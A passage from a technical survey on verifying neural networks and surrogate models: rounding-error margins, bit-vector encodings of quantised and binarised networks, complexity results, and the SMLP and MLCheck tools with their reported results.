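Szász and colleagues prove that bounds computed with outward rounding can also contain the program's result if the verifier performs the same additions in the same order and precision. They conclude that a verifier will need strong assumptions about the program. One could fix the library, the processor and the number of inputs per run, and choose settings that always add in the same order. Changing any of these later would invalidate the verifier's proof. If the order is unknown, the verifier would need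 the order that gives the lowest or highest result. Szász and colleagues suspect that finding this order is NP-hard, and they show that sorting the numbers does not work.

### Rounding margins

A looser limit on the error can be computed without searching for the worst order. When a program adds n numbers in any order, each number passes through at most n − 1 roundings. In 32-bit arithmetic, the total error is therefore at most about (n − 1)·2⁻²⁴ times the sum of the absolute values. For 1 + 1 + 2²⁴ − 2²⁴, this gives 3·2⁻²⁴·(2²⁵ + 2), or about 6. The exact sum is 2, so the result must lie between about −4 and 8, a range that includes both 2 and 0.

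The query then includes this limit as a margin. To prove that the program's output never exceeds 3, it is enough to prove that the exact output never exceeds 3 minus the largest possible error. This error is easy to bound for a tree ensemble because rounding occurs only when the tree outputs are added. If 100 trees have outputs between −0.5 and 0.5, the sum of the absolute values is at most 50, and the error is below 0.0003. If a solver proves that no input has an exact score above −0.0003, the program never returns a positive score, whatever the order of the additions. A base score adds one more number to the sum, which makes the margin slightly larger.

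In a network, errors pass from layer to layer, and their limits follow the same kind of recurrence as those for replaced activation curves. Murray uses it to restore the certificates. The network must not produce numbers too large for the format in any layer, and for every competing class the following must hold:

```
lead at x  −  L·ε  −  E(x)  −  E(near x)  >  0
```

The lead at x is how far the program's top class is ahead of the competing class. L limits how fast the exact lead, computed without rounding, can change with the input, and ε is the largest input change allowed. E(x) limits the rounding error in the lead at x, and E(near x) limits it for every input within ε of x. The proof uses both because it goes from the program's lead at x to the exact lead there, then to the exact lead at the changed input, and finally to the program's lead at that input. L doesn't apply to the program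 directly because rounding can shift the output by a fixed amount however close two inputs are.

This check rejected every wrong certificate that Murray had found. The price is that it also rejects some correct ones:

| Classifier | Certified, assuming exact arithmetic | With rounding margins | With measured margins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 95.74% | 95.50% | 95.65% |
| Clothing | 83.65% | 82.16% | 82.98% |
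| Small colour photographs | 46.12% | 18.90% | 32.95% |
| Particle collisions | 82.88% | 76.76% | 81.62% |
| Characters, 62 classes | 86.17% | 85.01% | 85.66% |
| Characters, 47 classes | 77.75% | 74.06% | 76.24% |

The last column uses smaller margins, which are possible because an additional 64-bit run of the model shows how large the numbers and errors are for a given input. The photographs lose the most because they have many input values and the allowed change is small. Rounding errors grow with the size of the input, so they are large relative to that change. The classifier with 62 classes has the same architecture but loses less, so the architecture does not explain the difference. With 64-bit numbers, the margins did not make any input fail the check, while with 16-bit numbers no input passed.

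How a tool accounts for rounding also affects how many images it can prove robust. GPUPoly, an older verifier, adds an allowance for rounding to every product inside its analysis, and these allowances build up across the layers. Murray compared the share of clothing images that the classifier labels correctly and a tool proves robust. For GPUPoly, this share fell from 49.43% to 17.49% in 32 bits, even though Murray had deliberately set the allowances too low. With Murray's measured margins, the share fell only from 79.54% to 79.08%.

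The margin has to come from a calculated limit on the rounding error. Jia and Rinard warn against proving a property for input changes up to 0.1 and then claiming it for changes up to 0.09999, because nothing guarantees that the rounding error fits into the difference. Murray's limits apply to programs that round each operation to the nearest representable number in the standard way. They do not cover smooth activation functions, whose own rounding would add further error terms, or special hardware that combines operations or computes in lower precision. Murray verified the underlying theorems with a proof assistant, but the program that applies the check has not been proved correct.

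## Encoding the machine's arithmetic bit by bit

A rounding margin keeps the formula in real arithmetic but rejects some properties that hold. The alternative is a formula that computes what the program computes, rounding included. Each number becomes a row of bits, each bit a true/false variable, and each operation the circuit that a processor would use. SMT solvers have a theory of *bit-vectors*, which are whole numbers of fixed width, for this purpose. They usually solve such formulas by *bit-blasting*, which means translating everything into true/false logic and running a SAT solver, a program that searches for a suitable assignment of true and false. Addition, for instance, goes from the lowest bit to the highest, using this rule at each position:

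```
sum bit     =  a xor b xor carry               (true if one or all three are true)
next carry  =  at least two of a, b, carry
```

### One neuron in 8-bit integers

Phones and embedded devices often run *quantised* networks, which compute with low-precision integers. Take the neuron ReLU(0.72·x1 − 0.31·x2 + 0.1) and store inputs, weights and outputs as whole numbers of 64ths. The weights become 46 and −20. Products of two such numbers count in 4,096ths, so the program stores the constant 0.1 on that scale, as 410. The inputs x1 = 0.9 and x2 = 0.5 become 58 and 32, and the neuron computes:

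| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply | 46 × 58 and −20 × 32 | 2,668 and −640 |
| Accumulate | 2,668 − 640 + 410 | 2,438 |
| Rescale | 2,438 / 64 | 38.09 |
| Round | down | 38 |
| Clip | to the range 0 to 127 | 38 |

The output 38 stands for 38/64, or about 0.594, while exact arithmetic gives 0.593. Clipping does the work of ReLU and also makes the result fit into 8 bits again. The formula has one line for the sum, one for rescaling and rounding, and one for clipping:

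```
s = 46·x1 − 20·x2 + 410
t = s >> 6
a = If(t < 0, 0, If(t > 127, 127, t))
```

The operation ">> 6" shifts the bits six places to the right, which divides by 64 and rounds down.

The sum needs a wider register than the inputs. *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks (Technical Report)* (Henzinger, Lechner and Žikelić, 2020) gives 2k + log₂(n) + 1 bits as a safe width for adding n products of k-bit numbers. That is 18 bits for this neuron and 27 for one with 784 inputs, and programs usually use 32. The formula can often use fewer. With inputs between 0 and 127, s lies between −2,130 and 6,252, which fits into 14 bits. Since t is at most 97, the upper clip never applies and the formula can omit it.

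Smooth activation functions become simple in principle. On 8-bit inputs, tanh is a table with 256 rows, and the formula needs no exponential.

### Counting the gates

Binary multiplication works like long multiplication. It multiplies each bit of one number by each bit of the other, and each of these partial products is true only if both bits are. Two 8-bit numbers give 64 partial products, which take about 56 one-bit adders to sum. A 32-bit floating-point number has a 24-bit *significand*, the part that holds its digits, and multiplying two significands takes 576 partial products and about 550 adders.

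Most of this work is unnecessary for a trained network because its weights are constants. In binary, 46 is 101110, so 46·x1 is the sum of four shifted copies of x1: 32·x1 + 8·x1 + 4·x1 + 2·x1. Neurons can also share results. If one connection needs 3·x and another needs 6·x, the second is the first shifted left by one bit. Henzinger and colleagues use such rules to remove multiplications from the formula.

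A polynomial model gains less because a term such as ab multiplies two inputs and needs the full multiplication circuit, while decision trees don't multiply anything.

Even with constant weights, the formulas are large. Henzinger and colleagues tested a network with 784 inputs, hidden layers of 64 and 32 neurons, and 10 outputs, which has 52,650 parameters. If each weight requires adding two or three shifted copies of its input, each about 20 bits wide, the sums need two to three million one-bit adders before any simplification. Encoded in real arithmetic, the same network is linear except for the 96 ReLUs in its hidden layers.

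### Floating-point formulas

SMT solvers also have a theory of floating-point numbers, in which every operation rounds as the format's standard prescribes. Constant weights help less here because additions also need large circuits. To add two floating-point numbers, the circuit shifts the smaller number's significand right by the difference between the exponents, adds the significands, moves the leading digit back into place and rounds. The length of the shift depends on the values, so the circuit must handle every possible length.

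One can also write the network as a C program and use a verifier for C code. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* reports the results of eight such verifiers on 912 neural-network tasks. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) lists these four as the ones with the most correct answers when they had no added code for mathematical functions:

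| Verifier | Correct proofs | Correct counterexamples | Wrong answers | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBMC | 66 | 305 | 121 | 420 |
| ESBMC | 76 | 86 | 0 | 750 |
| Pinaka | 44 | 71 | 82 | 715 |
| PeSCo | 24 | 25 | 10 | 853 |

The wrong answers from CBMC and Pinaka were false alarms, and all ten from PeSCo were wrong proofs. CBMC's false alarms fell from 121 to 25 when it could analyse the functions' code from musl, a C library. No verifier correctly proved more than 76 properties in any setting.

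### Quantised networks as bit-vector formulas

*How Many Bits Does it Take to Quantize Your Neural Network?* (Giacobbe, Henzinger and Lechner, 2020) introduced the first complete method for networks quantised to more than one bit. Its formula has the same three parts per neuron as the one above. The order of the additions greatly affects the solver's performance, even though every order gives the same integer. Adding 784 products one after another makes a chain of 783 additions, while adding them in pairs, then adding the results in pairs, and so on, takes only ten levels.

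Giacobbe and colleagues tested this on a handwritten-digit classifier with 890 neurons, including the 784 input pixels, at 6 to 10 bits. With the chain, the SMT solver Boolector timed out on every problem above 6 bits. With pairs, it found every attack (a small change to an image that alters its predicted digit) within 16 hours, with a median of 3 hours 41 minutes.

Henzinger and colleagues then added three simplifications: dropping clipping branches that never apply, using as few bits as the bounds allow, and sharing multiplications. With the 52,650-parameter network quantised to 6 bits, they checked whether changing each pixel by up to ε steps could alter the answer. Both columns use the same SAT solver:

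| ε | Solved with the earlier formula | Solved with the simplified formula |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92.9% | 100% |
| 2 | 20.2% | 94.9% |
| 3 | 2.1% | 74.0% |
| 4 | 1.0% | 55.7% |

The median time on the problems the solver finished fell from 2,798 seconds to 5. Almost all of the gain came from using bounds to simplify the clipping branches. With all three changes, the solver finished 318 problems. It finished 316 without the shared multiplications, 315 without the minimal widths, and only 88 without the branch simplification. As with ReLU networks in real arithmetic, removing cases helped far more than shortening the formula. Henzinger and colleagues suspect that the minimal widths and shared multiplications add dependencies between variables that hinder Boolector's quick first search.

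Using fewer bits does speed up solving, however. According to Henzinger and colleagues, the earlier study showed that dropping the lowest bit of every variable halves the solving time on average. Still, real-number tools can handle far larger networks, such as VGG16, at least when the inputs are allowed to vary only slightly.

### More bits are not always safer

A property that holds at 6 bits may fail at 8. For example, rounding 5/16 to the nearest value, with ties rounded up, gives 1/2 with one fractional bit, 1/4 with two and 3/8 with three. The property "the output stays below 0.3" is therefore false with one bit, true with two, and false again with three and in exact arithmetic.

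Giacobbe and colleagues built a network with one input, four hidden neurons and two outputs whose vulnerability to attack does not consistently rise or fall as bits are added. Around the input 3/2, an attack exists with two fractional bits but not with one or three. Around 9/2, an attack exists with one or three bits but not with two. They also found that Reluplex, which works in real arithmetic, gave wrong results for quantised versions of the digit classifier, more often with fewer bits.

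The same effect occurs on small trained networks. Sena, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Verifying Quantized Neural Networks using SMT-Based Model Checking*, checked networks for two datasets, Iris and Vocalic, at many bit widths. Some properties switched back and forth between holding and failing as the width changed. They suggest that these properties may already have been close to failing, so any small change in the arithmetic could make them fail.

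Giacobbe and colleagues also computed the largest difference in predicted mathematics grades between two students who differ only in gender. This gap was already substantial, and it changed more regularly, growing as the number of bits fell.

### Binarised networks

The extreme case is a *binarised* network, whose weights and neuron outputs are all 1 or −1. Let true stand for 1 and false for −1. A product is then 1 exactly when the input matches the weight, and a neuron outputs 1 when enough inputs match. With the weights 1, −1 and 1, it outputs 1 if at least two of the three match:

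```
(x1 and not x2)  or  (x1 and x3)  or  (not x2 and x3)
```

The formula contains no numbers, so a SAT solver can take it directly. Listing all sufficient groups of inputs works only for small neurons, since a neuron with 101 inputs has about 2 × 10²⁹ such groups. A circuit that counts the matches for the same neuron needs only about a hundred one-bit adders. Neurons in the same layer often agree on many weights, so they can share parts of the count. Henzinger and colleagues report that Cheng and colleagues used this sharing in 2018. They add that such methods could handle networks of decent size, but that binarised networks are not very common in practice.

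### How hard the problem is in principle

Henzinger and colleagues also proved that verifying quantised networks is PSPACE-hard if the property may use operations on individual bits. It is therefore at least as hard as every problem solvable with polynomial memory, a class that includes NP and is probably larger. Their proof encodes statements that alternate "for all" and "there is", such as "for every a there is a b that makes this formula true".

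If a formula has k "for all" variables, these have 2ᵏ combinations of values. A 2ᵏ-bit number can record a variable's value in every combination. The network outputs one such number per variable, and the property combines these numbers with bitwise "and", "or" and "not", which evaluates the formula for all combinations at once. The query stays short because writing down the width 2ᵏ takes only about k binary digits.

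This result led to the impression that quantisation itself makes verification harder. Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer (2026), in *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings*, give a fuller picture:

| Network | Linear properties | Bit-level properties |
|---|---|---|
| Weights already in the low-precision format | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| Exact weights, fixed-point width given separately | NP-complete | PSPACE-complete |
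| Exact weights, floating point with a fixed exponent width | NP-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| Exact weights, any floating-point format | NP-complete | PSPACE-hard |

The first row covers a network that is ready to run on a device. A proposed counterexample is then a short list of numbers, which can be checked by running the network on it. The extra hardness arises only when the properties are bit-level and the width is written as a number. A number with 31 binary digits can specify a width of more than a billion bits, and no real device computes with numbers that wide. Verifying the device-ready network and verifying its real-number counterpart are both NP-complete, but the measurements above show that they are not equally fast.

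The last row remains partly open because floating-point addition involves shifts. Alsmann and colleagues check a fixed-point calculation from the lowest bit upwards and store little more than the carries, however wide the numbers are. With floating point, they may also have to store as many bits as the longest shift, which can be exponentially long. The best known upper bound for this case is NEXPTIME, the class of problems whose proposed solutions may be exponentially long and take exponential time to check.

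### Networks that read graphs

A graph neural network takes a graph of any size as input, for example a power grid, and gives each vertex a list of numbers. Each layer computes new numbers for a vertex from its own numbers and the sum of its neighbours' numbers. With a *global readout*, the layer also uses the sum over all vertices. A typical question is whether the network classifies every power plant in every possible grid as essential if it has more than a thousand users.

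Such questions are decidable because the number of bits is fixed. Chernobrovkin and colleagues proved this in 2025 for quantised networks with readout. The intermediate values at a vertex can take only finitely many combinations, and it is enough to know how many vertices of each kind exist and how the kinds connect. The numbers also saturate: a sum too large for the format stays at the largest value, so all very large counts have the same effect. The proof assumes a fixed order of summation. It also assumes that adding a number c times equals multiplying it by c, which is true in some fixed-point formats but not in floating point.

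The number of kinds can be exponential, and searching for a counterexample is NEXPTIME-complete. NEXPTIME is provably larger than NP, so no polynomial-time algorithm for this search exists even if P = NP. Without a readout, the problem is PSPACE-complete. If the user limits the number of vertices, finding a counterexample becomes NP-complete.

In practice, even small graphs are difficult to check. Chernobrovkin and colleagues translated networks into C and checked them with ESBMC. Checking a tiny three-layer test network took 0.09 seconds for graphs with one vertex and 33 seconds for graphs with six. Checking a trained single-layer network with two numbers per vertex took 17 seconds for one vertex and an hour and a half for two. Their prototype supports ReLU and similar activation functions but not the sigmoid.

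### Agreement, speed and accuracy

A bit-exact formula can match the program more easily for an integer network than for a floating-point one, because adding integers in any order gives the same sum if the register is wide enough. A floating-point formula matches only if the program adds in the same order as the formula.

The integer formula still has to match the program's rescaling exactly. In the example neuron, the program adds the constant before it shifts, as in the definition by Henzinger and colleagues. In the definition by Giacobbe and colleagues, the shift comes first. The constant is then 6 and the shifted sum is 31, so the neuron outputs 37 instead of 38. The formula must also round in the same direction as the program. Giacobbe and colleagues describe their rounding as towards zero but encode it as a shift, which rounds down. For a sum of −100, rounding towards zero gives −1,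 while the shift gives −2.

An exact encoding loses the linear structure that fast solvers rely on. Even after a solver has decided which ReLUs are active, the integer network's output still changes in steps, and the solver must still work out how each value is rounded. Whole-number inputs are hard to handle on their own, because linear constraints on inputs of 0 and 1 can express a 3-SAT problem.

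Integer linear programming recovers some of this structure. QVIP, a method by Zhang and colleagues, encodes quantised networks exactly in this way, according to *Exact and Asymptotically Complete Robust Verifications of Neural Networks via Ising Solvers* (2026). For the example neuron, the rounding step can take this form, with t a whole number:

```
64·t  ≤  s  ≤  64·t + 63
```

If t may be any real number, the constraint becomes a strip around a straight line, much like the strips for tanh. Proofs remain valid, but the slack grows through the layers. With 6 fractional bits, one step is 1/64, so if the weights total 3 per neuron, the slack can reach 13/64, or about 0.2, after three layers. With 14 fractional bits, it would be below 0.001. Bit-exact formulas are therefore most useful for networks with very few bits, which also have the smallest circuits.

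Rounding the weights and then verifying the resulting network in real arithmetic, as Li and Li do for compressed networks, takes less computation than encoding the arithmetic bit by bit. The proof accounts for changes to the weights, such as 1.24 becoming 1.2, but not for the rounding inside each neuron, so it does not apply to the integer program.

Quantising also loses some accuracy. In the experiments by Chernobrovkin and colleagues, storing the weights in 8 bits changed the accuracy of graph networks by less than one percentage point in most cases, and by up to 2.6 points in a two-layer network tested on larger graphs. On protein data, simulated quantisation worked well down to 6 bits, but going from 5 bits to 4 lowered one network's accuracy by 7 points. The loss may be larger in a pure integer network, since the 8-bit versions kept the values between operations in floating point. A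 regression model with an 8-bit output can predict only 256 different values, which are about 0.4 apart on a scale from 0 to 100.

Accuracy alone is not a reliable guide to how many bits a network needs. Giacobbe and colleagues found that their digit classifier needed more bits to be acceptably robust than its accuracy suggested.

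## When the model itself only approximates a real system

Many encoded models are surrogates for a circuit, a simulator or a larger model. Even if the formula matches the running surrogate bit for bit, a property proved from it may not hold for the original. Carrying the proof over requires a bound on how much the two differ.

### From the surrogate to the system

Suppose the outputs of the surrogate and the system differ by at most e throughout a region of inputs. If the surrogate's output is at least c + e throughout the region, the system's output is at least c there. With e = 0.03 and a requirement of at least 0.9, the proof must show that the surrogate's output never falls below 0.93. Counterexamples need the same margin, so a surrogate output of 0.86 shows that the system violates the requirement at that input, while an output between 0.87 and 0.93 does not settle whether it does.

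A property that compares two inputs needs twice the margin, because the surrogate can be wrong at both. If the surrogate's output rises by more than 0.06 between two inputs, the system's output rises too. A property such as "stronger shaking never lowers the risk" never carries over completely, because when two inputs are close enough, the surrogate's output rises by less than the margin and the system's output might fall.

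### Why a test score does not supply the limit

SMLP reports two scores for a trained model, the mean squared error and R², which compares that error with the spread of the outputs and equals 1 for a perfect fit. A surrogate that is off by 0.005 on 99% of inputs and by 0.5 on the remaining 1% has a mean squared error of about 0.0025, and if the outputs have a standard deviation of 0.3, its R² is 0.97. Both scores look excellent, but e is 0.5. A test set of 100 random points has a 37% chance of missing the bad 1% entirely, and the scores then look even better.

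Pulina and Tacchella's robot network had this problem. At one input the solver returned, the network's error was 13 times the estimate for new inputs.

A solver that looks for the best setting tends to pick one whose output the surrogate overestimates. Suppose that 1,000 settings all give a system output of 0.80, and that the surrogate's errors on them are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.03. The surrogate's highest output among the 1,000 is then typically about 0.90. The solver returns the setting with that output, which is the one the surrogate overestimates most.

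A solution also tends to lie where there are few data. A box covering a tenth of the range of each of eight variables takes up one hundred-millionth of the input space. A million evenly spread samples would leave such a box empty 99% of the time. Brauße and colleagues observe in the SMLP manual that there are usually few training points near a solution, so the model probably represents the system poorly there.

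To get a real limit, one needs to know how fast the system's output can change. If every point of the region lies within a distance r of a measured point, then:

```
e  ≤  largest measured error + (L_system + L_surrogate)·r
```

Here L_system and L_surrogate are upper limits on how much each output can change per unit of distance. If the largest measured error is 0.01, L_system + L_surrogate = 2 and r = 0.01, then e is at most 0.03. Covering a region 0.1 wide in every variable takes a grid with five points per variable, which means 3,125 measurements for five variables and 390,625 for eight. A solver can compute L_surrogate from the formula, but L_system has to come from knowledge of the system, and if it is only a guess, e is also a guess.

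### The stability query

SMLP does not compute e, but its search for settings that tolerate small disturbances gives some protection against model error as well. As Brauße and colleagues write it, the query asks for this:

```
there is a setting p within its limits such that
    for every setting p' within distance r of p
    and every allowed input x,
        the model's output on (p', x) meets the requirements
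```

The neighbourhood around p matters because analog equipment never applies exactly the intended value. At Intel, this error can grow with the value, so the radius r is as large as 10% of the value for most settings.

The manual illustrates the query with a model that has one setting p between −2 and 2 and one input x between −1 and 1:

```
y = 0   if p ≤ 0 and x ≤ 0
y = x   if x > 0
y = p   otherwise
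```

Suppose the requirement is that y is at most 0. Every positive x violates it, so no setting of p works. If x can only lie between −1 and 0, p = 0 meets the requirement, but any increase in p breaks it. With r = 0.5, the valid settings are those from −2 to −0.5.

The query is hard for solvers because it combines "there is" with "for every". Brauße, Khasidashvili and Korovin (2020) published an example of such a formula with their data and noted that Z3 and CVC4, two leading SMT solvers, could not solve formulas of this kind.

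### Propose, refute, exclude

SMLP breaks the query into a series of ordinary ones, each of which only tests whether some assignment exists. As in the quadratic example, it proposes a setting p and looks for a counterexample q within r of p. If it finds one, it excludes every setting within r + δ of q and repeats. For a model with inputs, the proposed setting has to meet the requirements at only one allowed input, while the counterexample may use any allowed input.

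The exclusion is justified because any setting within r of q has q in its neighbourhood and therefore fails. A single counterexample removes a whole box of settings. If the loop excluded only the failed candidate, it could run forever, since there are infinitely many other real numbers to try.

For the example with x between −1 and 0, r = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, a run could go like this:

| Round | Candidate p | Counterexample q | Excluded settings |
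|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.3 | −0.3 to 0.9 |
| 2 | −0.4 | 0.05 | −0.55 to 0.65 |
| 3 | −1 | none | |

Without δ, the loop might never end. After the candidate −0.4 and the counterexample 0.05, it would exclude settings only down to −0.45. The solver could then propose −0.46, with the counterexample 0.02, then −0.49, and so on, getting closer to −0.5 each time. With δ, every new candidate is more than r + δ away from all earlier counterexamples, and each counterexample is within r of its own candidate. Any two candidates are therefore more than δ apart, and only finitely many fit into a bounded range. For five settings between 0 and 1 and δ = 0.01, there could in theory still be ten billion candidates, although each exclusion normally removes a box much wider than δ.

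Because of the margin, SMLP can miss a solution. In the example, −0.5 is a valid setting, but round 2 excludes it.

The same loop can also optimise. SMLP sets a threshold T and searches for a setting whose output stays at or above T throughout its neighbourhood. If one exists, T is a lower limit on the best achievable result, and otherwise it is an upper limit, subject to δ. SMLP then tries a threshold halfway between the two limits. Starting from the range 0 to 1, five rounds narrow the gap to about 0.03. The result can be well below the model's highest output, because a setting with a high output doesn't qualify if nearby settings have low outputs.

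### Results on Intel hardware

Brauße, Khasidashvili and Korovin (2020), in *Selecting Stable Safe Configurations for Systems Modelled by Neural Networks*, tested the loop on ten datasets from an Intel laboratory, five for transmitters and five for receivers. The output measures signal quality on a scale from 0 to 1. Each network had five to eight inputs, not counting the channel and the byte within it, and two hidden layers of 14 and 7 ReLU neurons.

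These networks are small, consistent with the 5 to 20 variables usual at Intel. In one case, 10 of 10,000 available variables were enough for a good classifier, and 30 for a regression model.

For each of the 16 combinations of channel and byte, SMLP looked for up to 100 separate regions where the output stayed above a threshold, trying thresholds in steps of 0.05. It also discarded regions in which a measured training sample violated the requirement, even if the model did not. Results for two pairs of datasets were:

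| Dataset | Best threshold proved | Time to find the regions, per combination |
|---|---|---|
| s2, receiver | 0.80 to 0.90 | 4 to 57 minutes |
| s2, transmitter | 0.85 to 0.90 | 42 seconds to 6 minutes |
| h1, receiver | 0.80 to 0.90 | 28 minutes to 7.3 hours |
| h1, transmitter | 0.85 to 0.90 | 6 minutes to 1.6 hours |

Each combination took between 233 and 11,211 solver calls. When the best threshold was below 0.90, another search proved that no region could exceed it by more than 0.1. There was no such search at 0.90, because it could only have proved the obvious limit of 1.

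SMLP found all 100 regions for most combinations, but only one region for one of the receiver bytes. A region that works for one byte often fails for another. On one channel of the s2 receiver, 87 of the 100 regions for byte 5 also worked for byte 6, but none worked for byte 2.

The researchers then compared the proofs with the real devices. For the h1 datasets, they drew 100 random samples from each region and had the laboratory measure the output:

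| Device | Regions proved on the network | Regions with no violation in the lab |
|---|---|---|
| Receiver | 1,600 | 790 (49%) |
| Transmitter | 1,463 | 1,106 (76%) |

The solver had proved that the network met the requirement at every point of all 3,063 regions, but in measurements the hardware violated it in 1,167 of them. The true number is probably higher, because 100 samples can miss small violations.

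### Bayesian optimisation for the search

The solver spends most of its time finding candidates and counterexamples. A faster but less reliable method can also find them, because running the model is enough to check any point it proposes. *Bayesian optimisation* looks for the highest or lowest value of a function using few evaluations. It fits a statistical model to the values seen so far, which estimates the function at every point and how uncertain each estimate is. It then evaluates the function at the most promising point, updates the estimates and repeats. It does not guarantee that the best point it finds is close to the true optimum.

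Brauße and colleagues use Bayesian optimisation for both searches, looking for a high output to find a candidate and for a low output in the candidate's neighbourhood to find a counterexample. If it finds nothing within a fixed number of tries, the SMT solver either finds a point or proves that there is none. Every final statement, whether "this setting is safe" or "no setting reaches T", therefore depends on an unsat answer from the solver.

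Standard Bayesian optimisers can't handle excluded regions. When one suggests an excluded setting, SMLP returns the lowest output found among the counterexamples that rule it out, instead of the model's output there. This steers the search away from the region.

The test covered six Intel networks, with a required accuracy of 0.05 and a limit of two days. These are the highest thresholds proved:

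| Network | Solver alone | With Bayesian optimisation | Time with Bayesian optimisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.95 | over 2 days |
| 2 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 2.3 hours |
| 3 | 0.95 | 1.00 | over 2 days |
| 4 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 9 minutes |
| 5 | 0.80 | 0.95 | over 2 days |
| 6 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 18 minutes |

The solver alone reached the time limit on all six. In the three runs that finished, the optimum lies between 1.00 and 1.05, subject to δ. In the other runs, the threshold is only a lower limit.

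Bayesian optimisation found counterexamples far more quickly than the solver, taking 0.16 seconds on average on the first network, compared with 40. But when it was used only for counterexamples, none of the six problems finished, and two had worse thresholds than with the solver alone. When it was used only for candidates, two problems finished. The candidates seem to matter more, since a poor one wastes a round however quickly its counterexample is found. The running time of Bayesian optimisation also grows with the cube of the number of points it collects, and its advantage over the solver faded after about 50 candidates.

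### The refinement loop

The laboratory measurements can also improve the surrogate. When SMLP finds a solution, the engineer samples the real system near that solution, adds the results to the training data, possibly with extra weight, and retrains. The surrogate becomes more accurate where the answer depends on it but may stay inaccurate elsewhere. This takes far fewer measurements than fitting the surrogate well over the whole range.

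When the task is to check a property, the next step in the loop depends on the solver's answer. Suppose the requirement is that y is at least 3, and the solver finds a small neighbourhood where the surrogate always violates it. The engineer samples the real system there. If the system also violates the requirement, the engineer has a real counterexample and the search ends. If it doesn't, the engineer adds the samples to the training data. A wider neighbourhood makes it more likely that some sample reproduces the violation.

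Even if the surrogate has no such counterexample, the system may violate the requirement. The manual suggests tightening the requirement, for instance to y ≥ 3.01, or shrinking the neighbourhood, so that the solver finds near-violations to test on the system. Proving y ≥ 3.01 on the surrogate establishes y ≥ 3 for the system only if e is at most 0.01, and the loop does not bound e. Because the loop concentrates measurements where the surrogate comes close to failing, it can miss violations where the surrogate is wrong by a wide margin.

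The engineer also has to repeat the proofs after each retraining. The solver may then return a setting in a different, sparsely sampled region, which starts the cycle again, and the cycle is not guaranteed to end. For the h1 devices, one round of measurements ruled out half of the receiver regions, so an engineer will probably need several rounds.

### Small copies of larger models

The original can also be a trained model that is too large to verify or that the user can only query. Sharma and colleagues designed MLCheck for this case. It works in a loop:

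1. Run the original on random inputs and train a decision tree or a small ReLU network on its answers. The default network has two hidden layers of ten neurons.
2. Translate the copy and the negated property into a formula and ask Z3 for counterexamples.
3. Run each counterexample on the original. If the original also violates the property, save it as a test case.
4. If it doesn't, add the input and the original's answer to the training data and retrain the copy.

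The copy can be crude because every counterexample is checked against the original. Sharma and colleagues limit the copy's weights to three decimal places to help the solver. This can't produce wrong results here, only candidate counterexamples that fail the check.

The fairness tests covered six types of classifier and two datasets, and counted pairs of people who differ in gender and get different predictions. In 10 of the 12 cases, one of the two versions of MLCheck found more such pairs than either of two specialised testing tools. For a logistic regression model of credit risk, the version with a tree found 145 pairs on average, while the specialised tools found 63 each.

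The choice of copy can determine whether the tool finds a counterexample. In another test, the original networks classified 10 by 10 pixel images of digits. Their training data contained a *trojan*, a pattern of pixels meant to make the network output a class the attacker chose. The property was that every image with the pattern gets this class, so a counterexample is an image on which the attack fails. With 10,000 manipulated training images, the version that used a small network as the copy found a counterexample in every run, for all 16 combinations of network and attack. The version that used a tree never found one, and neither did random testing.

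A user who relied on the tree would have seen no violations, although the property was false in all 16 cases. MLCheck claims only to be a testing tool. Proofs about the copy do not carry over to the original model without a limit on how much the two differ, and the same is true of the pruned networks that Pham and colleagues search.

### Proving that a copy is close

For a copy of a model, unlike a surrogate of a physical device, this limit is sometimes computable. If the original has a formula too, a single query can contain both models with the same inputs and look for the largest difference. Take a small ReLU network and a linear copy, with both inputs between 0 and 1:

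```
original:   y = ReLU(2·x1 − x2) + 0.5
copy:       t = 1.5·x1 − 0.5·x2 + 0.75
```

A MILP solver finds that the largest difference between t and y, in either direction, is 0.5, at x1 = 0.5 and x2 = 1. The margin e = 0.5 therefore holds for every allowed input, with no need for test data. The copy never exceeds 2.25, so the original never exceeds 2.75. Without the margin, one would wrongly conclude that the original never exceeds 2.25, although it reaches 2.5 at x1 = 1 and x2 = 0.

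However, this query contains every case split of the original, so for a large network it may be as hard as proving the property itself. Like pruning an ensemble, it is worthwhile mainly when many queries follow. It is also practical if the property concerns only a small region in which most of the original's neurons are stable.

Control engineering suits this approach because the original controller is often a known function of a few variables. A controller reads the state of a system, such as its position and speed, and computes the next control action. *Robust stabilization of polytopic systems via fast and reliable neural network-based approximations* (2022) replaces a traditional controller with a ReLU network, for systems whose exact behaviour may vary within known limits. It then uses the optimal value of a MILP problem to check whether the network is a reliable replacement. If the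 network passes, the system's state eventually enters a bounded region and stays there with the network in control. The check is sufficient but not necessary, so a network that fails it might still work.

If the original is a black box that can only be run, one can still measure how much the copy differs from it on a very large sample. If the difference is below e on a million random inputs, then with 95% confidence it exceeds e on fewer than about three in a million inputs from the same distribution. This is much stronger evidence than a hundred laboratory measurements can give, but a solver that searches the copy for extreme outputs may still return one of the exceptions.
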